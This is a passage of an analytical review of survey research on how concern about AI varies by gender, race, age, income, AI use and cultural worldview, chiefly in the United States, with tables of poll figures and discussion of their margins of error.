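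Lack of knowledge therefore seems a poor explanation, as it did when women in physics and other physical sciences rated nuclear technologies as riskier than their male colleagues did. Magistro has suggested that the gap comes from girls' socialisation and women's exclusion from science and engineering. The expert data fit poorly with socialisation, because the gap between women and men is wider among AI experts than among the public. They fit better with women being excluded within the field. About 75% of the experts thought that AI's designers did at least a fair job of considering men's views, while only 44% thought the same of women's views.

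### Concern for society

Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, asked whether worry about AI's effects on society keeps women from using it. They analysed 9,172 responses from the 2023 and 2024 rounds of a British government survey. About 21% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week, a gap of 5.3 points. The gap was 16.8 points among people who named mental health as a risk of AI and 9.3 points among those who named the environment.

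The researchers then combined worries about mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs into an index and trained statistical models to predict who used AI often. Among adults under 36, the index was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth for men. They interpret women's hesitation as a reasonable response to unresolved harms, not a lack of skill or confidence.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The models predicted poorly, scoring between 0.61 and 0.70 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The gap was still 4.7 points among people optimistic about society, though it should have closed there if worry about society caused it. The largest gap, 45.7 points, was among people who worried about mental health and knew a lot about AI, but this was one of many combinations, some of which could contain as few as 50 people. With 25 men and 25 women, the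 margin of error for a gap can reach about 28 points.

Stephany and Duszynski also compared people in the 2023 survey with similar people in the 2024 one. Among young women, those who were more optimistic about AI's effect on society used it more, with the share of frequent users rising from 14% to 34%. The rise among young men, from 22% to 38%, was not statistically significant. But the two rises, 20 points and 16, are close enough that the difference between the sexes may not be real, and the researchers say the design can't establish cause. Low use could also produce the concern, since people who have never found AI useful may have less reason to overlook its harms.

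The study is mainly about who uses AI, so it is only indirect evidence about who fears it. It is useful here mainly because it shows that caution about one's own prospects and concern about other people are hard to tell apart. The job experiment has the same ambiguity, since the jobs at stake belonged to workers at an imaginary company.

### Anxiety about AI

Psychologists have another possible explanation for the gender gap, unease about AI, which they measure with questionnaires. Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, gave one to 335 adults, nearly all Italian. Women's unease averaged 4.00 out of 7, and men's 3.52. Women also reported using AI less, knowing less about it and viewing it less positively. The largest of all the gender differences was in self-rated knowledge.

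Both men and women had more negative attitudes the more anxious they were, but the relationship was about twice as steep in men, so very anxious men and women held similar views, while calm women were less positive than calm men. Anxiety can't fully explain a gap that is clearest among the least anxious people. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers with an average age of 30. Some statements on the scale are about finding it stressful to learn how an AI product works, which is different from thinking AI is dangerous.

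*Exploring perceived AI substitution in future accounting frameworks* found that women were more anxious than men about AI but did not differ significantly from them in trust or in how adaptable they felt. The difference in anxiety was modest. A woman picked at random from the study would be more anxious than a man picked at random about 60% of the time.

Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, divided AI anxiety into nine parts and found a more mixed pattern among 1,151 adults in Türkiye. Men scored higher on fear of losing jobs to AI, the reverse of the result in Maryland. Women scored higher on fear of "cybernetic revolt", the idea that AI systems might act on their own or dominate people. Neither difference remained significant after correction for nine comparisons. The three differences that did remain significant were small, and concerned suspicion of surveillance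 and misuse, discomfort in dealing with AI systems, and willingness to learn about AI.

Women may also have specific reasons to fear AI that general scales don't measure. Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* (2023) cites deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos whose victims are mostly women. The Maryland poll gives this explanation little support, since men and women were about equally concerned about impersonation, but its question combined identity theft with manipulated images and did not mention sexual abuse.

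### Other countries and the risk of extinction

The direction of the gap is fairly consistent across the wealthy countries researchers have studied, but its size varies more. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *The gender gap in attitudes toward workplace technological change*, found a significant gap in a survey of ten advanced economies. In *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, a study of attitudes to AI at work in European countries, men were only slightly more positive than women, and people's acceptance depended much more on what the AI would do. These studies asked different questions, so their results can't show which countries have the widest gap.

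Women and men with the same training sometimes express similar levels of concern about AI, as 275 gum specialists did in *Educational gaps and factors associated with artificial intelligence adoption among Egyptian periodontists*. A sample of that size could miss a small gap, and the dentists were probably thinking about scans and diagnoses rather than AI in general.

Evidence that women are more worried about human extinction is much weaker. The Turkish questions on cybernetic revolt come closest, but the gender difference in the answers could easily be due to chance. AIPI's June question about losing control of AI systems showed almost no gap, but its one-sided wording makes it a weak test.

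A cautious person and a bold one can both put the chance of extinction at 5% and disagree about whether to accept that risk. So if caution is the main cause of the gender gap, men and women should differ more over whether to accept the danger than over how large it is. In Pew's survey, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. That 10-point gap is wider than the 7-point gap on harm to society, as this explanation predicts, but the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

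## Race and ethnicity

American women see more danger in AI than men do, much as they did with pollution and nuclear power, but the racial half of the white male effect does not hold for AI. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses the same February survey that Pew Research Center used to compare men and women, but breaks down the results by race. White adults were the most negative of the four groups about AI's effects on society and on their own lives.

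| Expected effect of AI over 20 years (%) | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society: negative | 43 | 36 | 35 | 24 |
| Society: positive | 15 | 18 | 15 | 30 |
| Society: not sure | 12 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Society: net score | −28 | −18 | −20 | +6 |
| Personally: negative | 33 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Personally: positive | 21 | 23 | 20 | 41 |
| Personally: not sure | 18 | 24 | 27 | 10 |
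| Personally: net score | −12 | −3 | −6 | +21 |

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the survey, gives margins of error of 1.9 points for white adults, 4.4 for Hispanic adults, 4.9 for Black adults and 5.6 for Asian adults. The 8-point gap between white and Black adults on negative answers about society exceeds its margin of about 5 points, and the 7-point gap between white and Hispanic adults also exceeds its margin. The difference between Hispanic and Black adults is too small to distinguish from sampling error. Asian adults' net score on personal effects (+21) is clearly above zero, but their net score on society (+6) may not be.

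### Are Black and Hispanic adults more hopeful or just less sure?

White and Black adults were equally likely (15%) to expect AI to have a positive effect on society. Black adults were less likely than white adults to expect a negative effect, and more likely, by the same amount, to be unsure or to expect equal good and bad effects.

Among people who gave an opinion, 49% of white adults, 44% of Hispanic adults, 43% of Black adults and 26% of Asian adults expected a negative effect on society. Leaving out unsure respondents narrows the gap between white and Black adults from 8 points to 6, and the gap between white and Hispanic adults from 7 to 5, both close to what chance could produce. But the older pattern, with people of colour more worried, doesn't reappear. Even if every unsure person expected a negative effect, the shares would be 55% of white adults, 54% of Hispanic adults and 53%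 of Black adults.

Age, income and party don't explain why white adults are more negative than Black adults. Black adults are on average younger, poorer and more Democratic, and in the same Pew survey young people, people on low incomes and Democrats were more negative about AI's effect on society than older people, the well-off and Republicans. The gap would probably have been wider if Pew had compared white and Black adults of the same age, income and party.

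Other polls also find white Americans at least as worried as Black Americans, though the size of the gap varies. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that 52% of white adults, 51% of Black adults and 47% of Hispanic adults were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later, AIPI found a gap of 26 points between white and Black voters on a similar question. Pew let people answer "equally concerned and excited", which 39% of white adults and 39% of Black adults chose, while AIPI made people pick a side. That may explain some of the difference, as may AIPI's small Black sample.

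### The optimism of Asian adults

Asian Americans use AI chatbots more than other groups. In Pew's February survey, 70% of Asian adults used them, compared with 46% of white adults and 49% of both Black and Hispanic adults. Nearly half of Asian adults (47%) used one every day, more than twice the share of white adults. Among people with jobs, 60% of Asian workers used chatbots for work, compared with 36% or 37% of workers in the other groups.

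Asian adults also tend to have higher incomes and more education than other Americans, and people with high incomes are more positive about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian adults still stood out after they accounted for gender, age, income and education. They did not control for occupation or experience with AI, so familiarity remains a possible explanation, though it appears to be a weak one when measured by awareness. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 20% expected a positive effect on society, compared with 13% of people who had heard a little. Asian adults were 22 points more likely than white adults to have heard a lot. Multiplying the two differences suggests that awareness accounts for about 1.5 points of a 15-point gap in optimism. Regular use may matter more than awareness, but optimists are also more likely to become regular users.

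Pew's Asian sample is also limited because Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its 554 Asian respondents represent English speakers. Asian Americans who speak little English are more likely to be older or recent immigrants and may know less about American chatbots, so Pew's figures for use and awareness may be too high. Its figures for optimism could be too high or too low, because the polling company Ipsos has repeatedly found people in China, Indonesia and Thailand more optimistic about AI than Americans are. Pew also combines people with roots in India, the Philippines, Vietnam and many other countries in a single column for Asian adults.

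Asian adults were optimistic about the outcome, but about six in ten or more of them said AI was advancing too quickly. Similar shares of white and Hispanic adults agreed, as did more than half of Black adults.

### Discrimination, jobs and personal harm

When asked about AI's effect on society, people decide for themselves which effects to consider. The groups might rank differently on questions about particular harms, most obviously racial bias. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, found that many facial recognition programs misidentified Black and Asian faces more often than white ones, which is serious if the police act on a match.

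Concern about discrimination does seem to follow the older pattern. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites work by Beets and colleagues (2023) in which Black respondents tended to be more concerned than white ones that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. That finding is about medicine, and recent figures by race on policing and surveillance are too scarce to show whether the same holds there.

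White Americans are again more pessimistic about jobs. In a July 2025 survey of 1,542 adults (Marist Poll, 2025), 69% of white respondents thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 63% of Black and 58% of Latino respondents. Judging by their weighted shares, the sample probably included about 170 Black and 230 Latino respondents, so the gap between white and Black respondents could be due to chance, but the gap between white and Latino respondents probably isn't. Marist recruited from online panels, and 62% of its Latino respondents said they used AI tools often or very often, which Pew's figures for chatbot use suggest is unusually high. They may therefore have been more optimistic than Latino Americans generally.

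People are more likely to say that AI's designers take good account of white adults than of Asian, Black or Hispanic adults. Pew Research Center (2025) asked the public in August 2024 how well designers consider the experiences and views of different groups. Among the public, 40% thought they did so at least somewhat well for white adults, 25% for Asian adults, 19% for Black adults and 17% for Hispanic adults. Among AI experts, the figures were 73%, 50%, 27% and 25%. The expert survey included too few Black or Hispanic people to report their answers separately, which gives some support to the public's impression.

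Black and Hispanic adults aren't the most negative about AI, so being overlooked doesn't seem to make people pessimistic about AI in general. Answers about designers also differed only modestly by the respondent's race. Perceived neglect may influence fears about biased decisions, as the findings on health discrimination suggest, but have little effect on how people expect AI to turn out overall.

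### Gender and race together

Testing the white male effect requires separate results for men and women within each racial group, and no national poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published these for a question about AI's dangers. The Quinnipiac University Poll breaks down concern about AI by party, gender, education, generation and income, but not by race. Pollsters could publish such results. In April, the NPR/PBS News/Marist Poll (2026) broke down other questions by gender, race and education combined, and Pew's sample is large enough to compare white men with white women to within about 4 points.

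The closest available breakdown comes from a January poll of 1,005 registered voters, described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026). Overall, 20% of voters said AI had harmed them personally, and the figure was highest among nonwhite women, at 33%. They make up about a sixth of registered voters, which would mean about 170 interviews and a margin of error of at least 7 points, so the result is probably not due to chance. However, it concerns harm people think they have already suffered, and the article gives no comparable figures for white men, white women or nonwhite men. White voters were also more likely than nonwhite voters to say that the use of AI was moving too fast.

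Pew's published totals also limit what the missing figures could be. White people make up about 61% of American adults, so for the national figure to be 40%, about 35% of people of colour must expect AI to harm society. If 35% of white men did too, 51% of white women would have to for white adults to average 43%. But women of all races average 43%, so the figure for women of colour would have to be about 30%, lower than for white men. Each point lower for white men would lower the figure for women of colour by more than a point. If Pew's numbers were exact, white men could not be the least worried of the four groups.

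The numbers are not exact. The old pattern would be barely possible if the true gender gap were 10 points instead of 7 and existed only among white people. A more natural guess is that men and women differ by about 7 points in every racial group. In that case, about 47% of white women, 40% of white men, 39% of women of colour and 32% of men of colour would expect harm. White men would be close to the national average, and men of colour would be the least worried.

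That guess could be wrong for Black Americans in particular, since Kahan and colleagues found almost no difference between Black men and women on environmental risks. Rivers, Arvai and Slovic (2010) looked for a counterpart of the white male effect among African Americans, whom earlier studies had mostly treated as a single group to compare with white respondents. Polls about AI still do this. Pew's 505 Black respondents would allow a comparison of men and women, but only a gap of about 10 points or more could be distinguished from chance.

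### Which explanation fits?

The vulnerability explanation, that people with little power over a hazard fear it more, fits these results worst. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 63% of white adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 47% of Hispanic adults, 45% of Black adults and 40% of Asian adults. White adults were also the most likely to want more control.

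Feeling powerless seems to have little to do with either the racial or the gender divide in concern about AI, even if the racial groups have switched in which one feels more powerless. In the same survey, white and Black adults differed by 18 points on control but by only 1 point on concern. Men and women were equally likely to say they had little or no control (57%), yet women were 10 points more likely to be more concerned than excited. Age may explain part of the racial difference on control, because 74% of people over 65 reported little or no control and white adults are older on average.

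Job exposure explains these differences only a little better. Pew estimated in 2023 that 24% of Asian workers and 20% of white workers were in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 15% of Black and 13% of Hispanic workers. This fits white adults being more pessimistic than Black and Hispanic adults, but Asian adults are the most optimistic despite having the highest exposure. Exposure can mean that AI helps with part of a person's work or that it replaces them, and many Asian workers may expect the help.

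Evidence from Sweden suggests that the gender and racial gaps in the white male effect have separate causes. Olofsson and Rashid (2011) found that Swedish men and women perceived risks similarly, while people with a foreign background perceived more risk than native Swedes. They attributed the effect to inequality rather than to being white or male, and argued that Sweden's relative equality between the sexes had removed the gender gap. In American opinion about AI, by contrast, the gender gap remains and the racial gap is reversed. Inequality could still explain why Black respondents worry more about discrimination, but not why white adults are more pessimistic overall.

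Trust matches the direction of the racial gaps better. Earlier work had found that race did not predict attitudes to AI, but in *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, participants of colour, especially Black participants, trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it. Participants of colour were also more likely to compare AI to a god or a genie, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine, so the higher trust did not come from seeing AI as weak. But trust in a product may just be another form of optimism about it. Slovic's argument was about trust in the institutions that run a technology, and testing it would require data by race on trust in AI companies and regulators.

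Identity defence is hard to judge from racial averages because it concerns a minority of white men with particular values. Such a minority may well exist for AI too. But white adults as a whole are the most pessimistic racial group, so either the minority is much smaller than it was for pollution and nuclear power, or other white Americans are alarmed enough to outweigh it.

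## Age, education, income and contact with AI

Older Americans used to worry about AI much more than young ones. That gap has nearly closed, because concern among adults under 30 has risen since 2023 while concern among older adults has stalled or fallen. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) tracks the change using a question about concern and excitement that Pew has asked every year since 2021.

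| More concerned than excited (%) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap, oldest minus youngest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 11 to 18 points in every age group. Since then it has risen another 13 points among adults under 30 but only 3 among those aged 30 to 49, and it has fallen 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Over the five years, the share of young adults who were more excited than concerned dropped from 25% to 11%.

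Pew's margin of error for adults under 30 was 4.3 points in its February survey and probably about 5 in the smaller June one. The remaining 4-point gap between the youngest and the oldest could therefore be due to chance. The 16-point rise among young adults since 2024 and the fall among people aged 50 to 64 are both far too large to be due to chance.

### Daily life and the next 20 years

Young adults are the most pessimistic age group on longer-term questions. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 38% of those aged 50 to 64 and 35% of those 65 and over. The oldest group's figure is low partly because 21% of them were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 52% of adults under 30 and about 44% of each older group expected a negative effect. One possible reason is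 that young adults are more likely than the oldest adults to expect to live through those 20 years.

NBC News (2026) found a similar pattern when it asked 1,000 registered voters in March how they felt about AI. Overall, 26% were positive, 46% negative and 27% neutral, for a net score of −20. NBC's article on the poll gave net scores of −44 for voters aged 18 to 34, −41 for women aged 18 to 49 and +2 for men over 50. Voters aged 18 to 34 made up a quarter of the sample, or roughly 250 people, so their score has a margin of error of about 10 points before weighting. The 46-point difference between them and men over 50 is too large to be due to chance.

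The size of that difference depends partly on comparing all young voters with older men only. For the national score to be −20, the other half of the electorate, men under 50 and women over 50, must have averaged about −21. Being young and being a woman therefore each seem to go with a worse opinion of AI, and the two seem to add up.

A Fox News poll in April also found that more voters under 30 thought AI hurts than helps in all six areas covered, including privacy, job creation and their own lives (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Voters aged 65 and over agreed on everything except America's competitiveness with other countries, where more thought AI helps than hurts. None of these polls asked about AI escaping human control, so they don't show which age group worries most about that.

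### Did young people change their minds?

A series like Pew's can move for three reasons. People may change their views as they get older (an age effect), people born at different times may differ throughout their lives (a generation effect), or events may change many people's minds at once (a period effect). Separating the three is hard because a person's birth year is just the survey year minus their age. Suppose concern rises by *a* points with each year of age, *g* points with each later year of birth and *p* points with each calendar year. Then, apart from a constant,

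concern = a × age + g × (year − age) + p × year = (a − g) × age + (p + g) × year

If a, p and g are the linear effects of age, survey year and birth year on concern, repeated surveys can measure only a − g and p + g. For example, older adults may have been more concerned in 2021 because ageing makes people wary or because people born earlier were always warier, and the same data fit both explanations.

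Concern among adults under 30 has recently risen too fast for ageing or generational turnover alone to explain. If ageing caused the whole 12-point age gap in 2021, getting five years older would add only about 1 point. The only newcomers to the under-30 group between 2024 and 2026 were 18- and 19-year-olds, who made up about a sixth of it. If everyone else had stayed at the 2024 level of 39%, the group could have reached only about 49% even if every newcomer was concerned. It reached 55%, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

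The rise in concern from 2021 to 2023 looks like an ordinary period effect, since it happened at every age and ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass audience, came out in 2022. Events after 2024 worried young people but had little effect on most older people.

Two explanations remain for why it affected the young most. People in their twenties may be more exposed because they are choosing careers and looking for first jobs, or their generation may be unusually wary of technology. If the cause is their stage of life, their concern should ease as they settle into careers, and the next group of twenty-somethings should be just as worried. If the cause is their generation, they should still be concerned in their thirties and forties. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could also track how individuals change, but its published series only compares age groups.

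### Jobs and schooling

Fear for jobs best matches the timing of the change in concern. The share of Pew respondents who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The next table compares this change with the change in concern.

| Change from 2024 to 2026 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect fewer jobs | +12 (61% to 73%) | +8 (66% to 74%) | +3 (69% to 72%) | +5 (58% to 63%) |
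| More concerned than excited | +16 | +4 | −9 | 0 |

The more a group's expectations of job loss rose, the more its concern about AI rose. Four age groups are too few to prove much, though, and general pessimism about AI could have raised both. The pattern also doesn't hold for the levels of expected job loss and concern, since people over 65 are the least likely to expect job losses and the most likely to be concerned. Expected job losses may explain why young people became more worried, but they don't explain why older people are worried.

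Gallup found similar results among young people. *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports its survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, most of Generation Z, in February and March. Since 2025, the share who said AI made them excited had fallen from 36% to 22%, and the share who said it made them angry had risen from 22% to 31%. Among those with jobs, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested that worsening prospects for entry-level workers may be causing the anger, and noted that the oldest members of the generation are the angriest.

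His explanation is an inference, but the age pattern suggests that stage of life matters more than generation. If wariness came from growing up with smartphones and social media, the youngest should be at least as angry as the oldest.

Schooling explains less of the change. Eight in ten of Gallup's respondents thought AI tools were likely to make learning harder, and 42% expected AI to hurt their ability to think carefully about information. But the 42% figure was not significantly different from 2025's, so this worry can't easily account for a 14-point fall in excitement. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) also reports that Gen Z adults were more likely than school pupils to think AI would make learning harder (83% against 74%), though many of those adults are presumably at university. Schools have become more open to AI. Among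 pupils whose school had an AI policy, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65% in a year.

### The well-off and everyone else

Americans with higher incomes have a more favourable opinion of AI. The pattern was similar for older hazards, where the white men who saw the least risk had higher incomes than other Americans. In the April poll, Fox News (2026) found that 43% of voters had a favourable opinion of AI and 54% an unfavourable one. Among voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, 54% were favourable.

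Pew's February survey suggests that the income divide over AI's effect on society is between upper-income people and everyone else. Pew classed a household of three as upper-income if it earned more than about $155,600 and as lower-income if it earned less than about $51,900.

| Expected effect of AI over 20 years (%) | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society: negative | 40 | 42 | 33 |
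| Society: positive | 14 | 16 | 23 |
| Personally: negative | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Personally: positive | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| Personally: not sure | 27 | 16 | 11 |

Middle-income people are as pessimistic about AI's effect on society as low-income people. People's optimism about how AI will affect them personally rises with each income group, and upper-income adults are the only group with more optimists than pessimists. People with money and established careers may reasonably expect AI to help them even if it harms others. The vulnerability explanation fits these results better than it fits the racial ones.

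The evidence on education is thinner. Balara reports that 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, 6 points above the average for all voters, but that figure mixes the effects of education and gender. Borwein's group separated the two and found that graduates of both sexes saw less risk than non-graduates.

### What the experts' optimism means

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public, as we would expect if people feared AI because it is unfamiliar. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults and a group of AI experts the same questions. The gender gap was wider among the experts than among the public.

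| Answer (%) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56 | 17 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39 | 64 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62 | 33 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25 | 56 |
| Highly concerned about people losing human connection | 37 | 57 |
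| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |

Knowing how AI works seems to affect which dangers people see, as well as how many. Experts worry as much as the public about bias and inaccurate information, and they are almost twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. More than half (56%) also worried more that government regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far, close to the public's figure.

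Experts may also be optimistic for reasons other than knowledge. People who expect a technology to do good are more likely to build a career on it, and they then usually profit from its success. Employers seem to matter too. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. The questions in the table are also about ordinary effects such as jobs and misinformation, so the experts' optimism shows little about how they judge the danger of AI escaping human control.

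### Does using AI reduce fear?

People who use AI more are much less afraid of it. In Gallup's survey, 28% of young people who used AI every day said it made them anxious and 18% said it made them angry. Among those who never used it, 60% said it made them anxious and 59% said it made them angry. AI excited 44% of daily users and 4% of those who never used it.

Using AI could change how people feel about it, or their feelings could affect whether they use it. The share of American adults using chatbots rose from about a third to about half between 2024 and 2026, while the share more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. If using AI reduced fear, concern should have fallen. People aged 50 to 64 are the only group in Pew's series whose concern clearly fell as their use rose. Adults aged 30 to 49 took up chatbots rapidly and became, if anything, slightly more concerned.

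Gallup's respondents used AI about as often in 2026 as in 2025, so a loss of users can't explain their worsening mood. Excitement fell by 18 points among daily users, compared with 14 points among young people as a whole. Daily users' anxiety and anger did not change significantly, so the rise in anger came mainly from people who use AI less. Regular use may protect against anger without preserving enthusiasm. An experiment that randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for some months could test this.

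Other influences can easily outweigh whatever effect using AI has on people's views. Pew found in February that 66% of adults under 30 and 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to harm society and 14% expected it to do good, compared with 33% and 23% of upper-income adults. People on high incomes are more likely to already have careers and savings, which many people under 30 are still trying to get.

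## Cultural worldviews

Two people of the same age, sex and income can still disagree about AI because they want different kinds of society. Kahan's theory of cultural cognition helped explain who feared pollution and nuclear power. For AI, the links between values and fear are weaker, and one runs in the opposite direction. It is also hard to tell what the theory implies about AI.

### What the theory predicts for AI

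Individualists and hierarchists tend to doubt the dangers of industry, since acknowledging those dangers would invite regulation and discredit the people in charge. By that reasoning, they should also doubt the dangers of AI, because private companies build it and many people who warn about it want governments to restrain those companies.

But AI also threatens things that hierarchists value. It may take over much of the work of managers, lawyers and doctors, whose positions earn them respect. Patients who trust a chatbot over their doctor also weaken an established authority. Individualists have reason to worry if governments and employers use AI to watch people. Egalitarians could see AI as harmful or helpful, because it might concentrate wealth and repeat old discrimination, or it might replace prejudiced officials and give poor people advice that only the rich could buy before.

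Any of these groups could therefore be alarmed or relaxed, depending on what they picture when they hear "AI". Asking about uses with a clearer meaning, such as policing or weapons, would test the theory better. The theory is hard to apply to AI that escapes human control, since such a system threatens officials, entrepreneurs and ordinary citizens alike. If the theory predicts anything about that danger, it is probably that the groups will agree.

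### A test from 2021

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, used worldview scales to study attitudes toward AI. In the spring of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they surveyed 3,524 American adults online and 425 master's students who had just finished an AI course at Georgia Tech, most of whom already worked in technical jobs.

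The survey measured four values with four statements each. Individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's scales. Risk aversion meant caution in everyday life, and techno-scepticism meant agreement with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Respondents rated the statements before the survey mentioned AI, so that their views on AI would not affect their ratings. They then said whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

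The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions that a computer estimates together. In simplified form, for each value:

perceived benefit = a × value + other traits + error

support = d × value + c × perceived benefit + other traits + error

A value can affect support directly (d) or indirectly, by changing how much benefit people expect (a × c), so its total effect is d + a × c. The researchers had to choose the direction of each influence in advance, because models with different directions can fit the same data equally well.

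Individualists expected more benefit from AI and were more willing to see it used, as the theory predicts for a product of private enterprise. Techno-sceptics were less willing. Egalitarians also expected more benefit and supported AI more, although in research on other technologies they are usually more suspicious. Risk-averse people were more supportive too, which is also the reverse of the usual pattern.

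O'Shaughnessy's group tested how much the four values mattered together by comparing the full model with one that removed every path from the values to the answers about AI. The second model used only traits such as age, education, income, race and political orientation.

| Share of the differences between respondents that the model explains (%) | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
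| AI will benefit me | 27.4 | 13.4 |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5 | 9.0 |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1 | 8.4 |

Adding the values at least doubles how much the model explains. (The researchers advised caution about the equivalent figure for support for using AI, so the table omits it.) This overstates the importance of worldviews, because the comparison removes all four values at once and one of them, techno-scepticism, is hardly a worldview. Worry about "where all this technology is leading" overlaps with attitudes to AI. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from individualism and egalitarianism alone.

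### Why egalitarians liked AI

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken hierarchies they dislike. That would fit the optimistic view that machines are unprejudiced, and fewer people had heard about biased algorithms in 2021 than today.

The result could also come partly from how the researchers measured the values. Earlier studies and their own pilot surveys had found that negatively worded statements made the scales unreliable, so they kept only statements where agreeing meant holding the value. People who tend to agree with any survey statement would score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and they might also agree that AI is beneficial. Some evidence supports this. The two values conflicted much more among the students than among the public, and most of that difference disappeared when the researchers excluded the least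 attentive respondents. But excluding them changed the main results only slightly, so careless answering can't explain everything.

Answers about the six specific uses of AI in the survey give the theory some support. Conservative and older respondents were less favourable than others to AI in general but more favourable to AI that predicts crime or controls weapons. Both uses strengthen the police or the army, so people who respect authority have a reason to approve. The results for egalitarians fit the theory less well, because egalitarians among the public were more supportive of AI weapons, while those among the students were less supportive. The researchers thought many members of the public may have responded to the survey's remark that such weapons would put fewer service members in danger.

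The study does not test the central claim of identity-protective cognition, which concerns people who combine particular values, above all white men who are both hierarchical and individualist. O'Shaughnessy's group analysed each value separately. They also asked about the benefits of AI and support for it, and introduced AI with examples such as spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis. A respondent could approve of all these uses and still fear a system that escapes its makers' control.

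### Expecting benefits and wanting rules

People who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more willing to see it used, but hardly differed from others on whether it needed rules. When the researchers removed perceived benefit as a predictor, the share of variation in people's views that their model explained fell only from 23.5% to 22.0% for careful management and from 20.1% to 19.0% for government regulation.

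Support for rules depended more on political orientation and individualism, which shape people's opinions of regulation in general. This makes sense if people's answers about regulating AI partly reflect their views of government. Someone who expects AI to be useful has a reason to want it used, but may or may not trust officials to supervise it. Conservatives saw less benefit in AI and were less willing to see it used, yet they were also less willing to have the government regulate it. People with high incomes or analytical jobs saw more benefit for themselves and were also more likely to want AI managed and regulated.

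So a group's worry about AI is a poor guide to whether it wants the government to act. Almost everyone also supported careful management, so there was little disagreement that perceived benefit could explain.

Values may also help to explain why experts are so much more optimistic than the public. The students were less techno-sceptical, risk-averse and individualist than the public, and more egalitarian. People at ease with technology are more likely to study computing, so some of their optimism probably predates their expertise. Professional self-interest seems a weaker explanation. The students were more positive than the public about self-driving cars and automated work, but slightly less likely to think that recommendation systems benefit society, even though their industry has a large financial stake in them.

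### Values in 24 countries

Newer research covers more people but uses different measures of values. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed 40,960 responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about morality, religion and politics. In 24 countries, including the United States, interviewers started in 2024 or 2025 and asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among people who answered good or bad, 57% said good.

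The researchers sorted respondents into 11 groups by values and social position, without using any data about AI, then compared the groups' views of it. Secular people who are liberal about private life and have little confidence in institutions were the most favourable, at 62%, and religious people with strict views on family morality were the least, at 49%. A typical group was only about 4 points from the overall average, and group membership explained just 0.7% of the differences between individuals.

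The best predictor by far was whether people thought that science and technology make the world better. When the researchers modelled each country separately, this belief ranked among the ten strongest predictors at least once in every country. In a set of ten mostly rich and secular countries, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 points more likely to think AI good for humanity. The difference was 8 points in a more mixed set of ten, which included Kenya, Peru and Malaysia. There was no reliable link in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, although people there were the most favourable to AI.

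In the United States, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* similarly found that people's concern about AI varied with their trust in science and with whether they preferred precaution to unrestricted innovation.

### Authority and inequality

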